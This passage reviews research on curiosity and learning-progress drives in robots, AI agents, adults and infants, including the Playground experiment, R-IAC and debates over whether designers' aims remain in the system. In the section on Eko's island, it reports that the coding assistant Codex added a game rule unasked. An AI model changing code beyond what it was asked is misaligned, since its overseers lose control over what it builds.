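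In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot acted at random for the first 250 actions, because all actions fell in one region and so looked equally promising. The first split separated the easy sounds from the others. Error fell quickly in the easy region, so the robot spent most of its time there. Its occasional random actions added examples to the other region, which later split into the random sounds and the hard ones. Once the robot could predict the easy sounds almost perfectly, it switched to the hard ones and began to split that region by wheel speed. It rarely made the random sounds, because its error there rose and then levelled off.

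Oudeyer and colleagues then compared IAC with random action and with a robot that always chose the action with the largest expected error. Every 100 actions, they paused learning and tested the robot's predictions on a separate set of examples, all from the hard zone.

Random action was ahead at first because a third of its actions fell in the hard zone, while the IAC robot was still practising in the easy one. After about 3,000 actions, the IAC robot moved to the hard zone and spent 85% of its time there. In a typical run, its error levelled off at around 5,000 actions, compared with 11,000 for random action. Over 100 repetitions, IAC reached its plateau about 2.6 times faster on average. The error-seeking robot did worse than IAC because it spent much of its time in situations where it had nothing to learn.

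This is good evidence that IAC can find a learnable activity among noise without knowing where to look. The gain was mostly in speed, since the final errors in the typical run were close, at 0.090 for IAC and 0.096 for random action. The experimenters also scored only the hard zone, which they already knew was the interesting one. Because the robot had just one transition, from easy to hard, the experiment couldn't show a longer developmental sequence.

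### The Playground Experiment

For a longer sequence, the researchers put a Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys around it. The AIBO ran IAC, and its builders supplied the following:

- three ready-made movements with five adjustable numbers between them: turning the head (pan and tilt), bashing with a leg (strength and angle) and crouching to bite (depth);
- three sensors that each gave a 0 or a 1, for seeing an object, having something in its mouth, and detecting something swinging in front of its head;
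- black-and-white visual tags on the toys, which the robot's vision software could easily detect;
- a toy it could bite and another it could bash, both within reach, since the robot couldn't walk;
- a world that reset itself, because the robot waited about a second after starting each action, by which time a bashed toy had stopped swinging;
- the type of predictor, the rule for splitting regions, and the numerical settings, including the splitting threshold, the averaging windows and the share of random actions.

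The researchers changed these settings between studies. In the 2004 Playground paper, for example, regions split at 50 examples and the robot acted at random 20% of the time.

The robot started with no information about how its movements and sensors were related. To detect a swinging toy, it had to bash in the right direction while looking that way, because the sensor was on its head. Most random actions had no effect on the toys.

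Psychologists use the word "affordance" for what an object allows a particular body to do with it. The bitable toy affords biting, and the hanging toy affords bashing. Oudeyer and colleagues describe one run in which the robot discovered both. After a period of random movement, it mostly looked around. It then tried biting, and after that bashing, in all directions without aiming at the toys. Next it moved its head back and forth around one object, learning how the object entered and left its view. Later it concentrated on biting the bitable toy, often successfully, and finally on bashing the hanging one.

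In the 2004 paper, the researchers also compared the curious robot with one that acted at random. During some periods late in a run, the curious robot directed the right action at the right toy 30 times as often as the random one. The researchers say they drew the boundaries between the phases themselves, to simplify the description.

### Two hundred simulated runs

A run with the real robot took most of a day. The researchers did several and saw similar patterns, but they needed many more to measure how regular the patterns were. So they recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and their results, and trained a program to predict the result of any action. Because the mat reset itself every time, the program didn't have to track where earlier actions had left the toys. The researchers then connected IAC to this program and ran 200 simulated experiments.

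To match the full expected sequence, a run had to start with a period of just looking. The robot then had to go through a period of biting without the right target before a period of biting the right toy, and likewise for bashing. Either biting or bashing could come first. The full sequence appeared in 34% of runs. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and a period of repeated successful bashing in 78% of runs.

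Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34% high, given how many different orders were possible. Most runs met the looser standard that drops the looking period, and in a large majority the robot concentrated on biting before bashing. In one of the exceptions, the robot bashed the right toy very early, before it had concentrated on anything else. The researchers compare this variety to the variety among infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit.

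The success rates are the more impressive result because the robot was not rewarded specifically for biting or bashing. It received the same kind of reward for predicting a failed bite as for predicting a successful one. It still spent long periods making successful contact, because whether an action would work was one of the few things on the mat that took time to learn.

The cause of the order is less clear. Oudeyer and colleagues link it to the number of settings each activity involves, which is two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. If they are right, robots with fewer settings for bashing than for biting would probably have taken up bashing first. The splitting rule also affects the order. The robot starts with large, mixed regions and can concentrate on biting one particular toy only after it has separated that from biting in general, so an early period of badly aimed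 biting is partly a result of how the regions form. The researchers didn't repeat the 200 runs with an error-seeking robot that used the same regions, so we can't tell how much of the sequence depended on rewarding progress.

### Adding a voice

In *The Discovery of Communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan extended the experiment to test whether a robot could become interested in vocal exchange without a specific drive to communicate. The learner could control the pitch and length of the sounds it made and sense the pitch and length of those it heard. They added a second AIBO as an "adult", which repeated the learner's sound at a lower pitch whenever the learner looked at it while vocalising.

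The learner first moved at random, then tried its movements one at a time, barking at the bitable toy and trying to bite the adult. It then learned which action worked on which toy. Finally, it concentrated on vocalising to the adult and listening to the imitations. Most runs followed this pattern, although no two were the same.

Oudeyer and Kaplan suggest that children might likewise come to communicate partly because it is interesting to learn. The experiment shows that this is possible in principle, but the adult robot had only one response and gave it reliably. Oudeyer and Kaplan concede that the learner had a dedicated channel for communication, because a sound could do nothing except trigger a reply. But they point out that the learner had to discover this, since its voice was at first just two more unlabelled numbers.

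They also explain why vocalising came last. The effects of a sound took longer to learn because pitch and length could take any value in a range, whereas the sensors for biting and bashing gave only a 0 or a 1. The builders' choice of how finely each sensor would measure therefore helped determine the order of the stages.

Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, use these experiments to question how people explain development. The robots passed through regular stages without an internal timetable, although an observer might assume they had one. The stages came from the interaction of the drive, the learning system, the body and the surroundings, and Oudeyer and Smith write that "none of these specific objectives were pre-programmed". They also describe later work in which a simulated learner explored a realistic model of the human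 vocal tract. It first learned to produce a voice, then unarticulated sounds, and then something like syllables. After that it gained more from imitating others than from exploring alone.

### Where IAC fell short

IAC was much less effective in a harder environment. Baranes and Oudeyer simulated a robot with two arms and a camera on the end of one arm. The camera could show the robot's other hand, clouds moving at random outside a window, or a blank wall. The useful thing to learn was how the angles of the four arm joints determined where the hand appeared in the picture. When the robot moved at random, the camera usually showed the clouds or the wall.

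Over 30 simulations of 100,000 actions each, IAC learned this relationship only slightly better than random exploration. Baranes and Oudeyer identify two faults in IAC. The robot always chose the region with the most progress, so if the program split a good region in two, the robot tended to explore one half and neglect the other. The regions also kept splitting as the robot gained experience, which restricted its exploration to smaller and smaller areas.

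Their improved version, R-IAC, chooses regions with a probability that rises with their progress, so it chooses regions with similar progress about equally often. It keeps the larger regions after splitting them, and it makes each split where learning progress differs most between the two sides. In a tenth of its actions, it chooses a region by progress and then the action in that region with the highest expected error. With R-IAC, the robot's hand spent about three times as long in or near the camera's view as with the other two methods, and the robot learned to predict the hand's position much more accurately. The robot could also use what it had learned to move its hand to chosen positions.

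R-IAC also produced the expected progression in another test, where an arm carried a one-pixel camera in a room with a checkerboard on one wall. The squares became smaller from left to right, which made them harder to predict. The robot looked first at the larger squares and gradually moved on to the smaller ones. IAC avoided the random pattern on the ceiling but didn't focus clearly on the checkerboard.

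Both systems reward learning progress, so the difference between them came from how they divided the space and chose actions. This weakens any general claim that a reward for progress will by itself organise a robot's development. Baranes and Oudeyer also say that what a robot eventually learns depends on the abilities of its prediction program as well as on R-IAC.

### The limits of a designed playground

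The Playground robot developed in a small environment that its builders had prepared. Oudeyer and colleagues deliberately kept its sensors and movements simple. They say that more complex behaviour will probably require richer ones, and that suitable ones are difficult to design. Children build large skills out of smaller ones, pursue goals, and apply what they learn in one situation to another, and the researchers didn't know how to get all of this from a system like theirs. A robot that described its experience at several levels, from raw movements to general concepts, would also need a way to compare progress between the levels.

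The vocal experiment had the same restriction. Oudeyer and Kaplan write that the structure of its space "was fixed and did not evolve", whereas a child who has played with sounds goes on to take an interest in what words mean. Later systems have learned their own task spaces or described tasks in language, but the original experiments offered a fixed set of relationships to discover. Once the robot had learned the ones it could, its reward would have fallen towards zero. The experiments therefore support the claim that a drive for progress can organise exploration within a given space, but they don't show development that continues without limit.

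The resetting mat also made the problem easier. On an ordinary floor, a toy that the robot knocks away stays away, and a robot that looks only one step ahead has no reason to do the dull work of getting back to it. Oudeyer and colleagues accept that robots outside the laboratory will need to plan further ahead. They also don't expect a progress drive to account for all of a child's development, and think it would work alongside other motives.

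Success is also hard to measure, because researchers usually score a robot on a task they have chosen, which doesn't suit a robot that is supposed to choose its own. Oudeyer and colleagues propose looking for increasing complexity instead, though they accept that complexity has no single objective measure and is "always related to a given observer". They suggest tracking the robot's own predictions and categories, applying mathematical measures of complexity to its behaviour, or dividing its history into stages as a child psychologist might. In the Playground Experiment they relied mainly on stages, and took the number of settings in each movement as a sign of its complexity.

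## The case that the designer's aims remain in the system

The builders of the Playground robot chose its sensors, movements, toys and type of predictor, and these choices affected what it learned and in what order. Sceptics think the same is true of every artificial system rewarded for progress. Different authors make different parts of their argument, which runs as follows:

1. Progress is always the progress of some learner, by some measure, on some set of tasks.
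2. In an artificial system, people chose the learner, the measure and the tasks, or chose the process that produced them.
3. With different choices, the same drive leads to different discoveries.
4. So the drive does not by itself settle what the system discovers.
5. People made these choices to get outcomes they wanted, so their aims remain in the system.

The fourth statement follows from the first three. The fifth needs separate support, because a choice can affect a result without anyone intending it to.

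The choice of measure can matter even when the learner and the data stay the same. In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber offers two ways to score a compressor: by the length of its program in bits, or by that length plus the logarithm of its running time, so that halving the time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. Suppose an agent finds a program that is five bits shorter but takes 64 times as long to run. This is five bits of progress by the first measure but a loss of one bit by the second, because the longer running time adds six bits to the score.

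### Who decides what counts as progress

Cloos and colleagues review curiosity rewards, agents that set their own goals, and systems such as PowerPlay. They accept that these can produce varied behaviour without a fixed task, but object that "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". The signal might be learning progress or novelty, and the generator might be a program that supplies new environments. The designer therefore still determines what counts as improvement, even if the agent can choose what to do.

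Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, start from enactive theories of mind, which hold that perceiving and thinking consist of skilled activity in the world. They separate the question of whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether its standards of success come from the agent itself, which discussions of autonomy often merge.

Ordinary supervised learning fails on both counts, because people provide the correct answers. A thermostat-like controller can tell how far it is from its target, but someone else set the target. A reinforcement learner can judge whether a whole course of action turned out well, but its reward function comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton regard learning progress as a step further, because it makes the standards less rigid. But they think full autonomy, with standards that arise from the agent's own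 organisation, "remains unrealized".

Rafiee and Sutton take their idea of full autonomy from living things. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some events are good or bad for it whether or not anyone has defined a reward. It isn't obvious how to build a machine like this, because an engineer who gives a robot a drive to keep its battery charged has chosen that standard too. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine should mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. Their criterion concerns where a standard comes from, so a machine could meet it and still discover very little.

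In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) object instead that intrinsic motivation keeps the agent focused on its current environment. Learning progress rewards the agent for modelling that environment more accurately, so it may end up with knowledge too specific to use elsewhere. The agent also develops its internal representations only as far as they help it earn reward. In their example, an agent in the game Minecraft builds a fortress suited to a forest and then has to move to a desert. Concentrating on general building techniques would have prepared it better.

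This criticism applies most directly to an agent that measures progress only on its current activity. Compression progress is measured over an agent's whole history, so an agent that has been in several environments earns reward for finding what they have in common. It still gets no reward for preparing for environments it has never met.

Zhou and colleagues propose instead to reward an agent for having a library of knowledge that it can change in many different and predictable ways. In their musical example, the library contains small programs that produce melodies, and the agent can combine them, generalise them or alter their settings. But a designer has to choose those operations and the language the programs are written in, so the sceptical argument applies to their proposal too.

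### Where rewards come from

A designer's purpose can also affect the reward without appearing in it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define a good reward by what happens to agents that learn from it. They start with an agent, a set of environments and an outer measure called fitness, which scores the agent's whole life. Then

best reward function = the r that gives the highest average F(h),

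where r is a candidate reward function, h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from the set, and F is fitness. The agent tries to maximise its reward and never uses F directly. A separate search over possible rewards uses F to decide which one the agent should have.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes in the corners. Fitness was the number of times it ate. A closed box could contain food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions.

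The best reward function gave the agent 0.5 for having eaten when both boxes were open and 0.3 when only one was. A hungry agent normally received −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when a box was half open. This difference made it worthwhile to open boxes that were still empty, so the agent spent the first half of its life playing with them and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward based on eating alone still had to learn in the second half that opening a box led to food.

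Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add an experiment in which the reward made up for a weakness in the learner. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when it reached it. Each time it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's planning method treated its current observation as complete, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. Over 10,000 steps, birds had these average results:

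| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random action) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird hadn't done recently in the same place. The search selected this formula because it led to more worms, though someone who saw only the formula might think the bird was exploring for its own sake.

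This reward would also count as intrinsic under the definition in Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because the agent can compute it entirely from what it observes during its life. That definition depends on what information goes into a reward, not on why somebody chose the formula. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness.

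These experiments show that a reward for play can serve an outside purpose, but not that every such reward does. Learning progress was not among the rewards that Singh and colleagues searched. A reward as specific as one for opening boxes reveals a good deal about the outer measure, because it would be useless if food were not kept in boxes. But if a reward for progress came out best under many different outer measures, it would reveal little about any one of them. Schmidhuber wants to build curiosity into agents because he expects it to be useful in this general way. That is still an aim, though a much broader one than getting a robot to open boxes.

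### Choices that carry an aim and choices that don't

The fifth step of the sceptical argument treats every choice as if it reflected an aim. Four things can affect what a system discovers or what people say it has discovered.

A designer's aim is an outcome that the designer wanted and chose some part of the system to produce. In the box experiment, for example, an open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues picked that number by experiment so that an agent would usually eat more by running between the boxes than by waiting at one. The agent with the best reward learned to run back and forth, which is the behavior the researchers had adjusted the world to favor.

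An inductive bias affects an agent whether or not anyone intended the effect. An engineer might choose the straight-line predictor from the earlier example only because it is fast and easy to program, with no opinion about the cycles the agent will then neglect. The same choice would reflect the engineer's aims if it were made to get the agent to study steady trends.

A resource limit restricts the learner's time, memory or computing power. Singh and colleagues note that their box agents generally didn't live long enough to learn the best possible behaviour. With unlimited time and a suitable learning method, a simple reward for eating would have been enough. Most limits exist because computers are slow or expensive, but a designer can also impose one deliberately. Belikov proposes limiting agents' energy so that they can't settle permanently into one routine, in the hope that their behaviour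 will keep becoming more complex. That limit serves a designer's aim, though it isn't meant to lead the agents to any particular discovery.

Observers also need a standard for judging the results. Cloos and colleagues put a language-model agent called Eko on a simulated island for thirty hours without a task, then tested what it had learned, for example by asking it to build the tallest tower it could in an hour. The test couldn't have influenced what Eko did earlier, because Eko had no information about it. But if the researchers had tried many versions of Eko, kept the one that built the tallest towers and published only its thirty hours of free activity, tall towers would have been an aim of the design, even though no instruction mentioned them. The fitness measure in the box experiment is used both to judge each life and to select which reward survives.

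### Changing one part at a time

A researcher can tell these cases apart by keeping the drive fixed, changing one part of the system and running it again several times. If the discoveries change, that part helps to shape them. It also carries an aim if the designer chose it to get those discoveries. The experiment can't show this, so the researcher needs evidence about the designer, such as design notes, rejected versions, or a record of which settings the designer adjusted after seeing the results.

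Eko's island shows how the method works, but nobody rewarded Eko for progress, so it does not test that drive. In the main experiment, thirteen agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, each with a file describing it as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues then ran five agents without this file and with shorter instructions, and found no clear difference in the range of activities.

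The researchers also replaced the model and its coding software. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The choice of model and software therefore had a large effect, but this doesn't establish that the researchers were aiming for towers and patterns when they chose Claude.

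Two of the island's rules each make possible a discovery that agents couldn't otherwise make, but only the first reflects an aim of the researchers. Under that rule, throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks on impact. The researchers added it to see whether agents would discover it, and almost all thirteen did. The second rule gives a thrown object part of the thrower's velocity, so a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher. About half of the agents discovered this, but the researchers hadn't known it was possible. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had added the rule, unasked, while writing the program for the island.

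Chance variation complicates the method. Eko's runs differed widely even with identical starting conditions. Eight of the thirteen agents climbed to the highest point on the island, while one never got onto a raised platform. Comparing two single runs could therefore be badly misleading.

Two parts of a system may also have the same effect, so removing one may change nothing. The agents without the curious persona still had memory files with instructions to record techniques and knowledge, and whenever they stopped, they were automatically told to continue doing whatever they wanted. We can't conclude from this comparison that instructions had no effect.

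Finally, a designer can't always change one part of an agent without affecting the others. If an agent gets a new predictor, its prediction errors change, and so do its rewards for the same experiences. In that case, keeping the drive fixed can only mean keeping the same formula for calculating progress.

### How advocates can reply

One reply to the sceptical argument is that every learner, including every human scientist, has some inductive bias. If bias were enough to make a discovery someone else's project, no person would ever have discovered anything independently. In Schmidhuber's theory, what is interesting already depends on the observer.

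This reply refutes the claim that a bias is automatically an aim, but anyone who makes it also concedes the fourth statement, that the drive alone doesn't settle what a system discovers. The comparison with people is also imperfect. Evolution shaped human curiosity without any aim, and Belikov points out that nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms. An engineer, however, can look at what a machine does, decide that it is dull and change the design. The more often this happens, the less the machine's biases resemble a person's.

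Because Schmidhuber's theory separates the goal from the means, an advocate can also argue that any narrow aim comes from the compressor or the reinforcement learner rather than the drive. This works as a defence of the theory, but anyone who builds a system from it must still choose those parts. Schmidhuber describes the algorithm that improves the compressor as "application-dependent".

Another reply is that although the rule is fixed, what offers progress changes as the agent learns, so a designer who writes the formula hasn't written a list of discoveries. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the designer must have known the results in advance, but it doesn't show that what the agent pursues can change without limit. The rule "visit the nearest town you haven't seen" gives a new destination after every trip, but someone who follows it only by car will never reach an island without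 a bridge.

Even where the sceptics are right that a designer's aims remain in the system, the system may still be target-free. The rock on Eko's island reflected an aim, since the researchers hoped agents would discover what it did. But the agents weren't told to discover it, and the system didn't count a run as a failure if they never did.

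## The case for progress as a way to divide effort among goals

The sceptical argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a drive for progress gives an agent its purposes. It matters less to researchers who accept that an agent's goals may come from its body, its surroundings, language or other people, and who use learning progress only to decide which of those goals the agent should practise next.

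### Goals from elsewhere

Much of this work concerns autotelic agents, which set and pursue their own goals. Oudeyer explains that an agent sets itself a goal by defining its own reward function. If the goal is to push a toy to the left, the reward might depend on how close the toy's actual direction is to left. The agent then learns to push the toy through ordinary reinforcement learning. At a higher level, the agent uses learning progress to choose which of its possible goals to work on.

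Oudeyer's example is a humanoid robot that Forestier and colleagues placed among several objects in 2017. Pushing a joystick moved a toy crane, and the crane could push a ball that the robot couldn't reach. If an engineer had rewarded the robot only for moving the ball, it would have taken a very long time to succeed, because random arm movements hardly ever touch the joystick, let alone push it the right way. The robot instead set goals for many objects and practised the ones on which it was improving fastest.

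The robot began by moving its hand. Sometimes the hand accidentally knocked a joystick, and the robot could learn from this because an attempt that misses one goal may still show how to reach another. The joysticks then offered the most progress, and practising with them led the robot to the crane and, within a few hours, to the ball. Nobody had told the robot that the ball mattered, but the researchers had set out objects that could act on one another. The robot also already perceived each object's position and movement separately, so from the start it could aim to move a particular object in a particular direction.

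Cédric Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues argue that autotelic agents should also take goals from language and culture, as children do. A sentence can describe an outcome the agent has never seen, and the agent can recombine the words to describe other outcomes.

In *From Language to Drives*, Diana Cerdas-Vargas, Alejandro Romero and Richard Duro let people supply a robot's goals directly. The designer still builds in some needs, such as a drive to explore. A user then says what the robot is for. One language model asks the user questions until the user agrees that it has understood, a second turns the answer into a list of end states with weights, and a third writes a formula for how far the robot is from each one. For "the red apple is on the right side of the table", the formula was

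drive = max(0, 0.5 − x),

where x is the apple's position across the table. With the apple at 0.3 the drive is 0.2, and it falls to zero once the apple passes the middle.

The researchers tested the system on 45 vaguely worded requests covering three tasks. It needed three rounds of questions on average when users could also show a picture, compared with 4.5 for text alone. It did worst at stacking cylinders by size, where 6 of 15 attempts failed to produce valid formulas, usually because the description was still ambiguous. In a separate test, a robot had to put a cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. It consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum.

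This is good evidence that people can give goals to a robot that also has motives of its own, but it doesn't test progress as a way to divide effort among those goals. A language model assigned the weights, and its prompt led it to weight later steps in a task more heavily than earlier ones.

### Why the rule can be general

Learning progress is a general measure because an agent can calculate it from just a record of its successes and failures at each goal, whether the goal is to stack blocks or translate a sentence. It doesn't supply the goals, so two agents that use it to divide their effort among different goals will learn different things. Both will still tend to leave goals they have mastered and goals on which they are making no progress.

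The disadvantage is that the record contains nothing about which goals are worth reaching. A household robot might improve faster at knocking cups off a table than at washing them. Its owner could correct this by multiplying progress on each goal by a weight, but the weights, like the goals, would then come from outside the rule. If washing improves by 4 points and has a weight of 5, it scores 20, while knocking cups off the table scores 10 if it improves by 10 points and has a weight of 1.

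The rule also isn't guaranteed to find the best division of effort. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) discusses mathematical models of how a student should divide study time. In these models, the best division depends heavily on the shape of each learning curve, which a real student doesn't know in advance. Recent progress is an easy way to guess the shape, but the guess will be poor for a skill that takes weeks of practice before any success appears, so an agent following its progress may give up too early.

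### Goals as the arms of a bandit

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. Each option is called an arm, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". Here the arms are goals and the payoff is learning progress. Practicing a goal changes its payoff, unlike playing an ordinary slot machine.

Suppose a robot like Oudeyer's has four goals and makes 100 attempts in each block of practice. It spends 5 attempts on every goal regardless, so that it can notice new progress, and shares out the other 80 in proportion to progress:

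attempts at a goal = 5 + 80 × (progress on that goal ÷ total progress on all goals).

Progress is the change in success rate between the last two blocks. The other robot in this example moves independently, so the learner sometimes "succeeds" in moving it by luck.

| Goal | Success in blocks 1 to 4 | Attempts in block 3 | Attempts in block 4 | Attempts in block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand | 50%, 80%, 90%, 90% | 65 | 25 | 5 |
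| Push the joystick | 10%, 20%, 50%, 70% | 25 | 65 | 45 |
| Move the ball | 0%, 0%, 0%, 20% | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Move the other robot | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After the second block, the hand has improved by 30 points and the joystick by 10, so the hand gets three-quarters of the 80 attempts. A block later the gains are reversed, and the joystick gets three-quarters. The ball gets only its 5 guaranteed attempts until the robot is good enough with the joystick to move the ball occasionally, and then it gets 45. A robot that always practised its weakest goal would have spent the first three blocks on the ball without success.

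If the robot later got worse at moving its hand, its ordinary learning progress would be negative, and the formula would need a rule for negative shares. Absolute learning progress avoids this problem. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) recommends it because results in machine learning suggest that the ordinary formula can be suboptimal.

Absolute values make luck more of a problem, however. If a goal succeeds by chance half the time and the agent compares two sets of 20 attempts, the two success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if the agent has learned nothing. Longer records reduce this error but make the agent slower to notice real progress. With thousands of goals, an agent can't make enough attempts at each one to measure them separately, a problem that the MAGELLAN system addresses.

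### Adults choosing what to learn

Ten and colleagues tested whether people use progress in this way. They analysed data from 382 adults who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. In each round, a player picked a family, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked, and immediately found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, they also differed in an irrelevant feature, and in the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn.

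After 15 required rounds with each family, everyone chose freely for 250 rounds. The researchers asked 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. The other 186 had no goal except to finish. Every player received one dollar regardless of performance.

Players with no set goal spent 33% of their time on the easiest family. Those expecting a test spent 37% on the random one, more than on any other. Even so, 52 of the 186 players with no set goal and 88 of the 196 who expected a test mastered all three learnable families.

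Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices with the formula

value of a family = a × recent success rate + b × recent progress,

where a and b are weights fitted to that player, and a higher value makes a choice more likely. They left out 17 players who hadn't mastered any family. For 71% of the remaining players who expected a test, and 74% of the others, this model fitted better than random choice or a model with only one of the two terms. The comparison penalised the model for having an extra weight.

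A better fit means that progress helped predict people's choices, but a player can respond to progress by moving away from it. On a common scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in the group expecting a test and 0.08 in the other. The standard deviation was about 0.63 in both, so many players must have had negative weights. These results are good evidence for the title's claim that people monitor progress, but not for the claim that they generally seek it.

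The players who sought progress learned more. Ten and colleagues compared players whose choices mainly followed progress with players who mainly chose families with low success rates. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. The second group also spent more time on the random family. The theory predicts this advantage, but the researchers formed the groups from the players' own behaviour, so some other difference between the players may account for part of it.

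The effect of the instructions is especially relevant to the middle position. They changed the average weight on success rate from 0.26, a preference for easy families, to −0.23, a preference for hard ones, but left the weight on progress almost unchanged. This would be expected if an outside goal alters what people want while a separate process tracks how fast they are improving. The support is weak, though, because the average progress weights are so close to zero.

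A second experiment on adults showed a clearer preference. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments containing noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved, they favoured environments where they expected to learn more and environments that looked new.

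### Infants and young children

Infants are a useful comparison because they can't be following instructions about what to learn. In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020), Poli, Serino and colleagues showed eight-month-olds a shape that appeared in the middle of a screen, vanished, and reappeared in one of four places. In each sequence, it reappeared in one particular place 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. The sequence ended after 15 trials or when the infant looked away for more than a second.

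The researchers calculated how much each appearance would change the expectations of an ideal learner. Suppose the learner starts by giving each place a probability of 25%. The shape appears in the top left, and the probabilities become 40% for that place and 20% for each of the others. That is an information gain of about 0.08 bits. Of the measures they compared, information gain best predicted how long the infants kept looking. Infants tended to look away when they had nothing more to learn from a sequence. Rietvelt and Poli, in a student project at Radboud University, replicated the group result with a new model but couldn't find reliable differences between individual infants.

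In *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) followed up infants from the original experiment and a later one. Information gain again predicted longer looking, with a coefficient of 66 and a standard error of 21, while surprise had no clear effect. Infants also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable. The researchers then compared each child's sensitivity to information gain with their IQ score at three and a half. Among 60 children, a flexible curve explained 22% of the variation in IQ, but the researchers found no relationship in the straight-line analysis they had registered in advance. The link appeared only in the most curious third, about 20 children, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

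These infant studies measure what an ideal learner would gain, which may differ from what a baby actually learned. A simpler explanation than progress is that infants just prefer medium complexity. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, found that seven- and eight-month-old infants were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising. An infant seeking progress would often do the same, because very easy and very hard material both offer little to learn. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to track how interest in the same material changes as the infant learns it.

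Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) built a hide-and-seek game for older children, described in *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*. Three characters hid behind a hedge, each with its own noisy pattern of hiding places, and children touched the screen where they thought a character would reappear. The children could switch characters whenever they liked and received no prize for good guesses. The researchers analysed data from 87 children, who played about 28 rounds on average.

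When children switched, they favoured characters with higher expected progress, as estimated by the model. Each additional unit of expected progress on the researchers' scale multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.42 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.99). The corresponding figure for novelty was 1.34 (1.16 to 1.58). Expected error had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that the children were seeking surprise.

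But as a group, the children didn't get measurably better at the game. Those who improved tended to leave a character when their progress on it was low, while those who did worse were more likely to leave when their progress was higher. Poli and colleagues suggest that some children were drawn to familiar characters, perhaps because they felt in control of them. Progress seems to be one of several influences on four-year-olds, and it doesn't affect some of them as the theory predicts.

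Children also have to decide whether to persist with one difficult task. Julia Leonard and colleagues reported in 2023 that young children adjust their effort to the trajectory of their own performance, which is close to learning progress. A newer experiment by Sarah Kiefer and colleagues concerns their level of success instead. Young children's willingness to attempt a challenge may depend on how well they think they did on earlier ones, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (2026). A child who did well throughout and a child who improved to the same level would have made different amounts of progress, but they might rate their performance similarly.

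### Goals that progress doesn't explain

Play is harder to explain. The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz have found that four- and five-year-olds at play take on extra effort they could easily avoid, although they act efficiently when they just need to get something done. A child who hops to the door on one foot has invented a goal and made an easy task harder. Progress might explain why the child keeps hopping until it becomes easy, but not why the child thought of hopping or preferred it to hundreds of other goals on which the child could have improved just as fast. This is consistent with the middle position, which doesn't require progress to generate goals, but that position then needs a separate theory of where such goals come from.

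One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. In a room with four doors leading to different places, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment, because its choice can produce four distinct outcomes. If all the doors open onto the same corridor, it has none. Empowerment and learning progress can favor different actions. Someone who already knows how to make a pickaxe makes no learning progress by making another, but the pickaxe lets them do things they couldn't do without it.

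*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Brändle and colleagues in which adults playing an alchemy game tended to create elements that made more reactions available. Lidayan and colleagues looked for something similar in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. Adults and children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes with no objective or visible score, and the researchers recorded achievements such as collecting wood or making tools. They also trained artificial agents from scratch for a million steps each.

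Adults explored further than agents rewarded for the variety of situations they visited or for a form of information gain. Children roughly matched the information-gain agents on everything except how much of the map they covered. In both age groups, people with higher empowerment reached more achievements. Children with higher information gain did not.

This doesn't establish that the players were seeking empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues summed empowerment over all the situations in a player's record and treated untried actions as giving little control, so a player who got further for any reason would tend to score higher. They also didn't compare empowerment with learning progress as this literature usually measures it, so their results can't show which guides people better.

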